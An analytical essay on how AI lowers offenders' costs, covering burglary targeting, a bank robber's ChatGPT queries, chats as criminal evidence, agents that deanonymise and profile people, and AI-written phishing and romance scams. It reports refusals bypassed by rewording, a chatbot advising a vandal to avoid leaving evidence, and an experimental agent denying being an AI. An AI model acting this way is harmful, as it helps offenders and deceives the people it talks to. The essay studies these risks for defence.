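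Much of what researchers know about burglars' choices comes from prisoners. Blevins, Kuhns and Lee (2012), in *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, surveyed 422 randomly selected burglars in prisons in North Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio. Sanders, Blevins and Kuhns (2016), in *Exploring and Understanding Differences Between Deliberate and Impulsive Male and Female Burglars*, compared burglars by how much they planned, apparently using the same survey. They classified 257 (68 percent) as impulsive and 119 (32 percent) as deliberate.

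If two thirds of burglars hardly search at all, cheaper search should make little difference to them. But the prisoners in the survey had about 13 arrests each on average, and Goodwin (2007), in *Burglary in Tasmania*, found that 49 of 60 imprisoned burglars had committed at least ten burglaries. Prison samples contain many people who burgle often and nobody who has always got away with it. Careful planners may be better at avoiding prison, so the deliberate share among all burglars could be higher. And by Cornish's distinction, some of the "impulsive" group may have been following a routine they no longer had to think about. (An alarm-industry foundation paid for the survey, according to Westside Seattle's *For tips on preventing crime, just ask a burglar*, but that matters more for its findings about alarms than for this split.)

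Burglars also tend to choose places they know. *Testing Ecological Theories of Offender Spatial Decision Making* explains that distance and street connections both affect which places a person gets to know. Most of the research finds more burglary on well-connected streets, although in theory they could have less crime because more people pass through and might intervene. Familiarity also gives a burglar a reason to return to a street he has already worked.

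Once a burglar is outside a house, he can see much of the useful information without any technology. *The 'oldest tricks in the book' don't work!*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes the home security firm Friedland's 2011 survey of former burglars. The householders' mistakes they mentioned most were open windows, valuables in view, keys hidden by the door, and parcels or post left outside. Uncollected post matters because it suggests that nobody is at home, and criminologists widely agree that burglars prefer empty houses.

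If burglars prefer empty homes, burglary should have fallen when Covid restrictions kept people at home. *Exploring the Immediate Effects of COVID-19 Containment Policies on Crime* tested this in Los Angeles and found no significant change in burglary in the first four weeks. This is only weak evidence against the preference, because police counts of burglary usually include shops and offices, many of which the restrictions left empty.

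The Friedland survey also found that 78 percent of former burglars believed current thieves used social media to choose where to break in, and nearly three quarters thought Google Street View played a role. Time's *Burglars Now Using Twitter, Facebook Against You* misreported the first figure as the share of burglars who use such sites this way, though it did mention that only 50 people answered. The widely quoted 78 percent therefore represents about 39 people's opinions of what others were doing, collected by a company that sells home security, and doesn't measure how many burglars search online.

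The average distance between burglars' homes and their targets might be a better measure. If online maps let burglars learn about unfamiliar streets with little effort, that distance should have grown as the maps spread.

### Burglaries of athletes' homes

On the evening of 9 December 2024, burglars took nearly $300,000 worth of jewellery, luggage and other goods from the home of Cincinnati Bengals quarterback Joe Burrow while he was in Texas for a game. Chappell (2025) reports in *Burglary of Joe Burrow's home is linked to a pattern* that the FBI connects the burglary to travelling crews it calls South American Theft Groups. Burglars had recently targeted the homes of other famous players, including Travis Kelce and Luka Doncic.

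In an affidavit, an FBI agent wrote that these groups look for expensive houses that back onto golf courses, walking trails or undeveloped land. They often travel in rental cars, carry false documents and sometimes keep a phone number for less than a month. The burglaries are clearly planned, but it is harder to say whether the targeting is opportunistic, because the crews seem to select for both wealth and weak protection. An athlete's income makes the house worth a long drive, and anyone can look up when the owner will be at an away game.

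It is also unclear how much the burglars relied on the internet. Chappell doesn't explain how they found Burrow's house. The FBI advises people not to mention on social media that they are on holiday, which suggests it thinks burglars read such posts. But the burglars didn't need Burrow's posts to learn where he was that night, because the game schedule was public.

Cheaper search probably changes few decisions for a crew like this. If a buyer of stolen goods paid only a tenth of what Burrow's property was worth, the proceeds would still be $30,000, or $10,000 for each of the three Chilean men who face federal charges over the burglary. Investigators tracked a rented Volkswagen from Florida to Cincinnati and back. A few days of car hire and some hours of research would cost far less than those proceeds.

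Finding a buyer may be the harder part, especially for jewellery that bears a famous player's number. In February 2025 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of two men who ran a Manhattan pawn shop, and accused them of buying stolen goods from at least five burglary crews since 2020. One of them had allegedly been in touch with a suspect in the Burrow case less than a week before the burglary. The buyers may also have influenced where burglars stole. Witnesses said the pair coached thieves to steal outside New York, so that the goods would be easier to resell and harder for police to trace.

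The burglars did not plan for what came afterwards. According to the FBI, a photograph from the next day shows several suspects with the stolen goods. When the Ohio highway patrol stopped their car in January, one of the men was wearing a Bengals hat, and a T-shirt from Burrow's old university was in the back.

### Customers of a cleaning app

In one Los Angeles case, the victims may have found the alleged burglars online. LAPD's *Commercial Crimes Division's Major Theft Task Force Arrest "Cleaning Service" Burglary Crew* (2025) describes the arrest of two women that September. Police say the women created fake profiles on a cleaning app, used them to get into customers' homes and committed several burglaries in the San Fernando Valley. Detectives found $50,000 in cash and expensive handbags belonging to multiple victims. The statement covers only the arrests and the police's allegations.

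If the allegations are right, the app made burglary easier in several ways. Customers contacted the thieves, gave them an address and let them in, and a cleaner can see what is worth taking without arousing suspicion. The thieves had to be good at winning people's trust instead of forcing windows. They also accepted a risk that most burglars avoid, because their customers had seen their faces and an app normally keeps records of profiles and bookings.

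The police don't say whether the women chose among their customers. If they robbed whoever booked them, their targeting was opportunistic even though they planned the scheme carefully. But detectives also found GPS trackers and camouflaged trail cameras, which suggest more selective targeting, since a thief has little need for them when a customer has already invited her in. The LAPD says the women belonged to a larger transnational group, which may have been watching other targets. Thieves can do a good deal of scouting with cheap electronics and no AI.

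### What ChatGPT added to a bank robbery

On 10 February 2026, Deron Lewis-Payne, aged 23, walked into a bank in Omaha, Nebraska, pointed a pistol at two employees and threatened to kill them. He left with about $9,175. According to the Justice Department, he had asked ChatGPT beforehand about police response times, how to strip and repair his model of handgun, and how to obtain ammunition as a convicted felon (Agbo, 2026, *23-year-old man jailed 121 months for bank robbery planned with ChatGPT*).

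The Justice Department's account, as Agbo reports it, lists the robber's questions but not ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT may have helped him, refused or got things wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged the robbery in its monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Bank Robber Uses ChatGPT to Plan Crime, Receives Prison Sentence* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary with the claim that "AI directly facilitated the crime," which the evidence doesn't establish.

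Even good answers to all of Lewis-Payne's questions would have helped with only part of the crime. He used Google Maps for directions to the bank, and he didn't need a chatbot to learn that bank robbers wave a gun and demand money. He also told the employees to leave out dye packs, which stain stolen notes, but nothing in the account suggests that he learned this from ChatGPT. He stole cash, which he could spend directly, and he apparently spent some of it on shoes and clothes at a shopping mall. Advice on repairing the gun could have mattered more, but only if the gun was broken, and the account has no mention of that.

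The question about response times fits Felson and Clarke's point that offenders mostly fear someone stopping them on the spot. Lewis-Payne did get away from the bank. But *Überfall geht schief* (Stuttgarter Zeitung, 2026) reports that he wore no mask and that cameras recorded his face, his red Nike slides, and his car's number plate and rust spots. None of his reported questions was about cameras. A beginner may not know which mistakes will get him caught, and so may not ask about them. A tool that only answers questions can therefore leave his worst mistakes uncorrected, though a more forthcoming assistant could in principle point them out without being asked.

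Lewis-Payne pleaded guilty, and in August 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 37 months for the robbery and a further 84 for brandishing the gun. He had stolen about $9,200, of which investigators recovered $2,397.

More is known about ChatGPT's answers in a Missouri case, because police released a transcript. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that a student, Ryan Schaefer, consulted the chatbot after damaging 17 vehicles, and that it advised him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence. A defence lawyer would also tell a client to stay quiet, but helping someone avoid leaving evidence is a different matter. Advice given after the damage can't have made the crime easier to commit. At most it could have helped Schaefer avoid getting caught, but he was caught, pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received probation.

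### How chats become evidence

Lewis-Payne admitted driving the car but at first denied the robbery. *Chiede a ChatGPT come rapinare una banca, poi viene arrestato e condannato* (Ripoli, 2026) reports that he agreed to a search of his phone, where officers found the chats. These were useful because they showed him preparing, but Ripoli's suggestion that he was caught through them rather than the cameras seems overstated. Investigators already had his face and his car on camera, and a search of his homes turned up most of the clothes he had worn and a band for banknotes.

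Police can sometimes get a suspect's chatbot conversations without the suspect's phone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that a court could require the company to produce them. Levenson explains in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* that American law treats these conversations much like Google searches or phone records, without the special protection given to what people tell their lawyer or doctor. Yet suspects often assume that their chats are confidential and ask very direct questions, according to Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and attorney.

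Florida prosecutors say a man asked ChatGPT in April 2026 what would happen to a person put in a rubbish bag and thrown in a dumpster. When the chatbot replied that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked, "How would they find out." His roommate and another graduate student disappeared days later. The man faces two murder charges and had not entered a plea when Levenson wrote.

Search histories already provided evidence of this kind. In 2025 a jury convicted Brian Walshe of murdering his wife after prosecutors showed it his Google searches about disposing of a body. A conversation may reveal more than a list of searches, because people explain their situation and ask follow-up questions, but it can still be ambiguous. A man accused of starting a fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in California had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. Prosecutors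 argue that he was inventing an innocent explanation, but a careless smoker might have asked the same thing out of worry. The man pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer asked the court to exclude some of the chats.

In the inequality pV > s + c + qF, a saved chat raises q, and it could also raise F if a court takes it as proof that the crime was premeditated. But if Kolochenko is right that suspects think their chats are private, the records will help convict people without deterring many of them. Courts could also lose access to some of this evidence. Altman wants stronger privacy protection for conversations with AI, and the historian Nils Gilman has called for a legal privilege like the one for doctors and lawyers, because people increasingly use chatbots for the same kinds of advice.

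### Why scouting by AI agents might go unrecorded

None of the accounts above mentions an AI agent that chose a building to rob. Lewis-Payne typed questions into a chatbot and looked up the bank himself. This is only weak evidence that offenders don't use agents this way, because most of what is known about criminals' use of chatbots comes from people the police had already identified. Police can't search the phone of a burglar they never identify. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures, as they do for violence for hire, and can't show how often a chatbot helped someone succeed.

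An arrest might not reveal an agent's role either. Prosecutors can often prove that a burglar entered a house without finding out how he picked it, and a guilty plea leaves them little reason to ask. The agent's searches might also look innocent, because home buyers study the same maps and photographs.

If burglars do adopt agents, those who plan their burglaries, work alone and know only a few neighbourhoods would probably gain the most. Impulsive burglars do little searching that an agent could replace, and travelling crews already have the resources to search. An agent could check many more homes than a local burglar could walk past. It might also connect a holiday post to an address, because agents can now identify people cheaply from scraps of information. The burglar would still have to get into the house and sell what he took. The crews that robbed athletes allegedly used a pawn shop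 in Manhattan to sell what they stole.

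## AI agents that identify and profile people

Stalkers and blackmailers need information about a particular person, whereas a burglar can choose a house without knowing who lives there. Much of that information is already online, scattered across old posts, photographs and public records. Putting it together used to take hours of skilled work, so most people were safe because nobody would go to the trouble. Experiments in 2026 showed that AI agents can do much of this work for a few dollars. There is far less evidence about how often offenders use agents this way.

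American law calls this kind of protection practical obscurity. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) notes that European judges have protected something similar. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, even though the notice was public.

A few facts are often enough to single someone out, so obscurity has always depended on the effort needed to find and match them. Latanya Sweeney showed that a postcode, a birth date and a gender could identify 87 percent of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. But their method needed structured data, so a person still had to read unstructured text such as forum posts.

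### Unmasking Hacker News users

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find the real person behind a pseudonymous account. A language model reads the account's posts and infers facts about the person, such as their profession or city. An agent then searches the web for people who fit, compares them with the profile, and either names someone or abstains.

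To check the answers, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their profiles. The agent named 226 of these users correctly, named the wrong person for 25 and abstained on 86. (That leaves one user unaccounted for.)

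The method correctly identified 226 of the 338 people who had a match to find. This share, called recall, was 67 percent. The method made 251 guesses, so its precision, the share of guesses that were right, was 90 percent. An agent that guesses only when it is nearly certain will have high precision but low recall.

Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to investigate, and all the agent experiments together cost less than $2,000. At that rate, investigating the Hacker News users would cost between $338 and $1,352, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. But an offender wouldn't know which 25 of the 251 names were wrong, and checking them all by hand could easily cost more than the search. If he didn't check, 25 strangers might suffer for what someone else had posted.

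Lermen and colleagues also tested a related method on fixed collections of profiles, where they could compare it with an adaptation of the Netflix technique. In one test, it matched LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts. In the other two, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into two profiles, either by film community or by date, and asked the method to match them. The table gives recall at 99 percent precision:

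| Matching task | Profiles to match | Candidates | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, earlier and later posts | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The older method did little better at 90 percent precision. The 45.1 percent figure is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 33 percent for the same precision and number of candidates, but either figure is a large improvement on 0.1 percent.

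The film test was harder because the profiles contained only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had just one film in common across their two profiles. At 90 percent precision, the method identified 3.1 percent of users with one film in common and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more. People who post more are much easier to identify, even if no single post identifies them.

### How far the result extends

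People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In two smaller tests on Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics, with 5 wrong guesses, and 9 of 36 people who had posted in a careers forum, with one wrong guess. The careers posts tended to be about generic software work, which many people do.

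Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same in harder cases even if recall falls, so a guess would still probably be correct. That doesn't quite follow, because precision also depends on the number of correct guesses. Suppose the agent tried to identify 338 people who hid more carefully, and it still made 25 wrong guesses but had a tenth of the recall. It would name about 23 people correctly, so more than half of its guesses would be wrong. A stricter confidence threshold could restore precision, but the agent would then identify even fewer people.

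One test involved people whose identities the researchers didn't know in advance. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and the researchers judged 9 of its 11 identifications to be correct. That count is uncertain because they had no list of the real names to check against.

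A larger pool of candidates makes the task only somewhat harder. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45 percent for a million candidates and 27 percent for 100 million. The last figure deserves little weight because it assumes the trend holds for a pool more than a thousand times the size of the largest one tested.

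A more serious problem is that many accounts may have no match to find, because their owners have no other relevant presence online. If m is the share of accounts that do have a match, then

precision = mR / (mR + mW + (1 − m)U)

where R is recall, W is the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and U is the share of unmatchable accounts that get any name at all. When m is small, nearly everything depends on U. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one version of their method would keep about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

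That estimate is uncertain because the test included only about 5,000 accounts with no match. When matches are this rare, a single false match among those accounts would have cut precision to about 4 percent, so the method must have made none at the chosen threshold. But zero false matches in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2 percent. The method may work well at such low match rates, but the test was too small to show it.

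### What safeguards did

AI companies train models to refuse some harmful requests. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports that agents in the Lermen experiments sometimes refused to help, but small changes to the wording got around the refusals each time. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably block this use, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or compare.

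Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, found that refusals depended heavily on how people accessed a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests to profile someone when the researchers used it through Google's "deep research" product, but only one in 30 when they used it inside an agent they had built. Most of the other models they tested with web search never refused. These models are no longer current, but the contrast suggests that a safeguard in one product may do little to stop someone who can build their own agent.

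### From a name to a dossier

An offender may already know the victim's name and want to learn everything else. Chen and colleagues gave their agent the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, then checked the facts it found by hand. They compared several versions of the agent with human experts:

| Who searched | Facts per person | Accuracy of facts | Time per person |
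|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3 per person. The agent found far more than the experts did, but it made mistakes that they avoided. At 93 percent accuracy, about 7 of the 96 facts would be wrong. The researchers chose academics because so much about them is public, so the result is close to a worst case for privacy.

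Paleka and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Hacker News study, ran a more thorough investigation with volunteers. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the experiment, reports that their agent wrote dossiers on about 140 people, 89 of whom read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire. The average dossier was about 12,800 words long and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work.

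Some findings came from combining facts that looked harmless separately. The agent compared the dates of one volunteer's two relationships and exposed an affair. It worked out another's home address from a family email domain that contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. People can't prevent all of this by being careful, because friends and relatives also post about them.

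The researchers also hired three professional investigators to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators answered 55 percent correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78 percent with an average budget of $70. Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators couldn't interview witnesses or visit places, as they might in a normal case. But a blackmailer in another country couldn't easily do those things either, so the comparison is fairer for remote offenders.

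Almost 97 percent of the volunteers who answered found at least one error. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3 percent of the statements were false and another 2 percent could not be confirmed or ruled out. In one case, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the agent also wrongly accused one participant of exaggerating their achievements, and that 13 percent of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. A reader who recognises many true details in a dossier is likely to believe the false ones too.

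Planting false information did little to confuse the agent. One volunteer changed details such as a birth year and a home town on social media, and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent reported that he seemed to be obscuring his identity on purpose. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, using up an extra 5 percent of the budget. This was one person's attempt, so better decoys might still work.

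People keep some of their most private information on their phones. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 people installed an app that sent data such as their photos, calendars and contacts to a language model. The model often, but not always, drew accurate conclusions about the personal lives of participants and people they knew. An offender would need access to the phone, which is much harder to get than web search results, but an abusive partner may already have it.

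### Where a photograph was taken

Photographs can reveal where someone lives or spends time. Phones often store coordinates in the image file. A platform can remove these during upload, but the street signs, shopfronts and hills stay in the picture. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 AI models and found that most were better than non-experts at inferring locations from images. *GEO-Detective* (2025) gave an agent tools to search for similar images and examine parts of a picture, much as a person would.

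Beating non-experts doesn't take much accuracy, since most people would struggle to name the right city. A stalker usually needs a street or a building. But even a rough location can help an agent that also reads the person's posts, because it rules out most of the people who might otherwise fit. A picture someone posts immediately may also show where they are now, which is more dangerous than showing where they were months ago.

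Researchers are working on defences. *GeoCloak* (2026) proposes using a model to find the revealing details in a picture and edit them while leaving most of the scene intact. *Not Where You Think* (2026) also uses models' reasoning to protect locations. Both protect only pictures that people edit before posting, so they don't help with pictures already online.

A profile can also start from a photo of a face. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. Such a tool could help police identify a suspect, but it could also help a man find the home of a woman he had photographed on a train.

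### Whom cheaper search puts at risk

In the inequality pV > s + c + qF, these agents mainly reduce s, the search cost. They also reduce the skill needed, because the user no longer has to know how investigators work. How much this matters probably varies a lot among stalking, harassment and extortion.

A determined stalker may be willing to spend every evening looking for someone, so being hard to find never protected people much unless the stalker lacked the skill to search. People who have moved away from an abusive former partner are probably in the most danger. The former partner already knows their relatives, habits and old usernames, and an agent could use these to look for their new address. Even a small chance of success matters, because one correct answer can put someone's life at risk.

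Cheap search probably changes more for casual harassers than for determined ones. Someone who is angry about a post might pay $4 for an AI agent to identify its author but would never have spent a weekend finding out. They could then contact the author's employer or publish the author's address (doxing). If the agent names the wrong person, the harasser may never notice, and anyone who joins in will harass someone who didn't write the post.

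Extortion comes closest to the hypothesis about opportunistic targeting. A blackmailer might threaten to reveal who is behind embarrassing anonymous accounts. At $6 per correct identification, 1,000 names would cost him $6,000. If one person in 100 paid, he would need $600 from each payer to break even. If he instead hired an investigator who took four hours per name at $72 an hour, he would need $28,800 from each. The response rate is invented, but the example illustrates how people with modest savings could become worth threatening. At 90 percent precision, he would also have about 111 wrong names, and sending those people threats would cost him almost nothing.

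A blackmailer could also use profiles to look for people who are rich or have the most to lose, making his targeting less opportunistic. Fraudsters can use the same details to write more convincing messages. A victim receiving threats from an anonymous account could also ask an agent to identify the sender, which would raise q, the offender's chance of getting caught, at least if he had posted enough elsewhere.

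### How much of this is happening

The experiments measure what agents can do, not how often criminals use them. Nearly all the subjects had volunteered or already revealed who they were. As with burglary, real cases may go unrecorded, because a victim may never learn how an offender found them. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, warns that new tools automatically connect leaked data, accounts and addresses, so people can take part in mass harassment without investigative skills. This establishes that less skill is needed, but not how many people have used such tools for harassment.

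There is better evidence that ordinary AI products have exposed people without any offender building an agent. Chen and colleagues examined the reaction to a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled information on students without permission. The post drew more than 2,000 comments, many from people who felt violated or helpless, and some described doxing and distress. The researchers used a language model to help sort the comments and didn't verify the experiences in them, so the study is better evidence of public alarm than of the number of victims.

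They also found that, in some cases, AI search tools kept showing personal details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. When they reported these problems to the platforms, some didn't reply, two asked for more information, and only one said it intended to act.

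## Fraud: how AI changes which victims are worth pursuing

An AI agent can profile a stranger for a few dollars, but a fraudster still has to persuade that stranger to pay. Persuasion can take weeks of messages, and most people who answer never send any money. This labour has long limited whom scammers pursue. Language models make the conversations much cheaper, so in theory people who are warier or poorer than the usual victims should become profitable to pursue. Experiments support parts of this theory, but figures on actual fraud don't yet clearly show such a shift.

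### Why scam emails were so implausible

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, examines emails that promise a share of a large African fortune. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and a further 34 percent mentioned another West African country. Mentioning Nigeria seems like a mistake, because the country was so well known for scams that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to people who typed its name, and a scammer could just as easily claim to be in Switzerland.

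Herley argues that the scammer benefits when most people laugh at the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes somebody's time, and that time is wasted if the person plays along for a while and then backs out. The scammer can't tell from an address who is gullible, so he uses a story that only very gullible people will answer.

Herley calls a person viable if the scammer would end up with that person's money. Let d be the share of viable people in a group, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere. Talking to the whole group is profitable when dG > (1 − d)C, which is the same as

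d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a conversation takes $20 of labour and a victim pays $2,000. Then C is $20, G is $1,980, and the scammer needs at least 1 percent of the people who reply to pay. He can send a million people either an implausible email or a plausible one, with these (invented) results:

| | Implausible email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 25 |
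| Takings | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit at $20 a conversation | $18,000 | −$52,000 |
| Profit at 20 cents a conversation | $19,980 | $48,980 |

At $20 a conversation, the plausible email finds more victims than the story about Nigeria but loses money, because only 0.5 percent of the people who answer it pay. If a language model cuts the cost to 20 cents, the scammer breaks even when just 0.01 percent pay, and the plausible email becomes the better choice. It becomes more profitable than the Nigeria story once a conversation costs less than $6, because it brings in $30,000 more from 5,000 more conversations. The extra money comes from 15 additional victims who would have ignored the Nigeria story.

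The same arithmetic applies to victims with less money. The next table gives the expected profit from one conversation with each kind of person:

| Who replies | Chance of paying | Amount | Profit at $20 | Profit at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible, with savings | 10% | $2,000 | $180 | $199.80 |
| Wary, with savings | 0.3% | $2,000 | −$14 | $5.80 |
| Gullible, with little money | 10% | $100 | −$10 | $9.80 |
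| Wary, with little money | 0.3% | $100 | −$19.70 | $0.10 |

Only the first group is worth pursuing with human labour, but a cheap enough machine makes all four worthwhile. In the inequality pV > s + c + qF, the model has reduced c, the cost of carrying out the crime, so the scammer has less reason to be selective about victims. Herley treats spam as the extreme case, in which there is no reason to leave anyone out if contacting people costs nothing.

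Cheaper conversation would probably increase the number of attempts much more than the number of victims. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer can rank people by how promising they look, but only imperfectly. One person in 100 is viable, and a success earns nine times what a failure costs. The scammer profits most by pursuing 34 percent of the viable people and 1.3 percent of everyone else. If the cost of a conversation falls by 90 percent, the most profitable strategy in the same model is to pursue about 80 percent of the viable people and 17 percent of the others. The scammer then finds 2.4 times as many victims and bothers about 13 times as many people who will never pay.

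These calculations leave out any work a human has to do at the end. If taking the money requires $150 of an experienced scammer's time, a victim with $100 isn't worth pursuing even when the conversation is free. So the prediction about poorer victims depends on automating the whole fraud, whereas warier victims with savings become worth pursuing as soon as the early conversation gets cheap.

### Experiments with phishing emails

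Phishing emails try to make the recipient click a link or give up a password, usually by posing as someone trustworthy. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a personal email and sent it. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who had given their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing. Each person received one of four kinds of email:

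| Kind of email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the fully automated emails runs from roughly 35 to 71 percent. The AI clearly beat the spam, but the experiment was too small to show that it matched the experts. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each one. The larger difference was in time and money. The team took about 34 minutes to research and write an email by hand for each recipient, and the tool did it for about four cents. The tool's research was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent.

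Heiding and colleagues then estimated what a criminal could earn. They assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136, so an automated email brings in

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72

After about 14 cents of costs, a phisher on an average Russian wage would recover the $16,120 it takes to build the tool once he had emailed 10,213 people. If only 0.6 percent of clicks led to payment, he would need 54,123. (Coding agents have probably made such a tool much cheaper to build since 2024.)

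The conversion rates come from legitimate online marketing, because no credible figures existed for phishing. More importantly, the estimate leaves out the labour of turning a click into money, which matters most in Herley's argument. The profit on each click is about $2.90, or 32 minutes of work at the assumed wage. If a human had to spend longer than that on everyone who clicked, there would be no profit.

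Older people are a natural group to test because they lose the most to fraud. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked a link. This rate is lower than in the earlier experiment, but that doesn't mean older people are harder to fool, because the earlier emails drew on research into each recipient, while one of these offered free coffee at a charity event. We also can't tell from the study whether older people are easier to fool, or whether AI writes better bait than people do, because it had no younger participants and no human-written emails. The volunteers knew they had joined a study of emails, which may have made them more cautious.

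Both experiments counted clicks, and nobody lost any money. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) is further from real fraud because, for ethical reasons, it asked participants to rate how suspicious emails seemed. Each participant rated two harmless emails and three phishing emails, which were either all AI-written or all real. These ratings can show whether a message looks genuine, but they provide little evidence of whether the recipient would pay.

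### A week of conversation with a machine

Romance-baiting scams depend much more on conversation. The scammer befriends or courts someone over weeks, then steers them toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do the befriending. Participants believed they were chatting on WhatsApp with two people for a study of online relationships. One was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It added typing errors and delays, remembered conversations from earlier days and got back in touch when a conversation lapsed.

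On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. The model persuaded 46 percent of the 22 participants who finished the study, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent. Participants also reported trusting the model more, and sent it most of their messages. Some suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

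The difference in compliance is uncertain because only about ten people complied with the model and four with the human. Every participant met both partners, so the difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the model. The partners also recommended different apps. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which some people may have preferred. The trust result (p = 0.007) is stronger evidence that participants liked the model.

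The human partners were recruits from a university with six hours of training, not scammers, and they chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better. The models are also well out of date, and a current one would probably be at least as persuasive. The study asked participants to spend 15 minutes a day with each partner, so it couldn't measure how many people would otherwise have stopped answering in the first few hours.

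After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but participants may instead have noticed something odd at the time and had no reason to act on it. If so, people who expect to meet machines online could be harder to fool than these participants were.

### What scammers already use

The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Most were survivors of human trafficking whom syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get draft replies, and used it to make their own writing sound more upper-class and to translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. The work therefore takes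 less skill, since a worker no longer needs to know the victim's language.

Some compounds were testing whether one worker could use a model to talk to several victims at once, but nobody described a scam in which AI built the whole relationship. The main obstacle was price, because trafficked labour, according to insiders, still cost less than API access to a model. The syndicates had already used coercion to reduce what Herley calls C, the cost of each attack.

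Even with such cheap labour, the syndicates didn't pursue everyone. One worker described having to learn each person's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue. Gressel and colleagues report that operators dropped people who had limited means, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts. According to the theory, AI will make these people worth pursuing. That depends partly on the last stage of the scam, when senior specialists take over and extract the money. In a Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the earlier stages. If AI took over those stages and gained the trust of many more victims, the specialists would still have limited time and would presumably spend it on the richest.

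There is other evidence that fraudsters use AI to sort victims. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to screen large numbers of people before a human operator talks to them. Implausible emails used to do this screening. A bot can also catch people who would have deleted such an email, because it can start with a believable story and identify during the call who is likely to pay.

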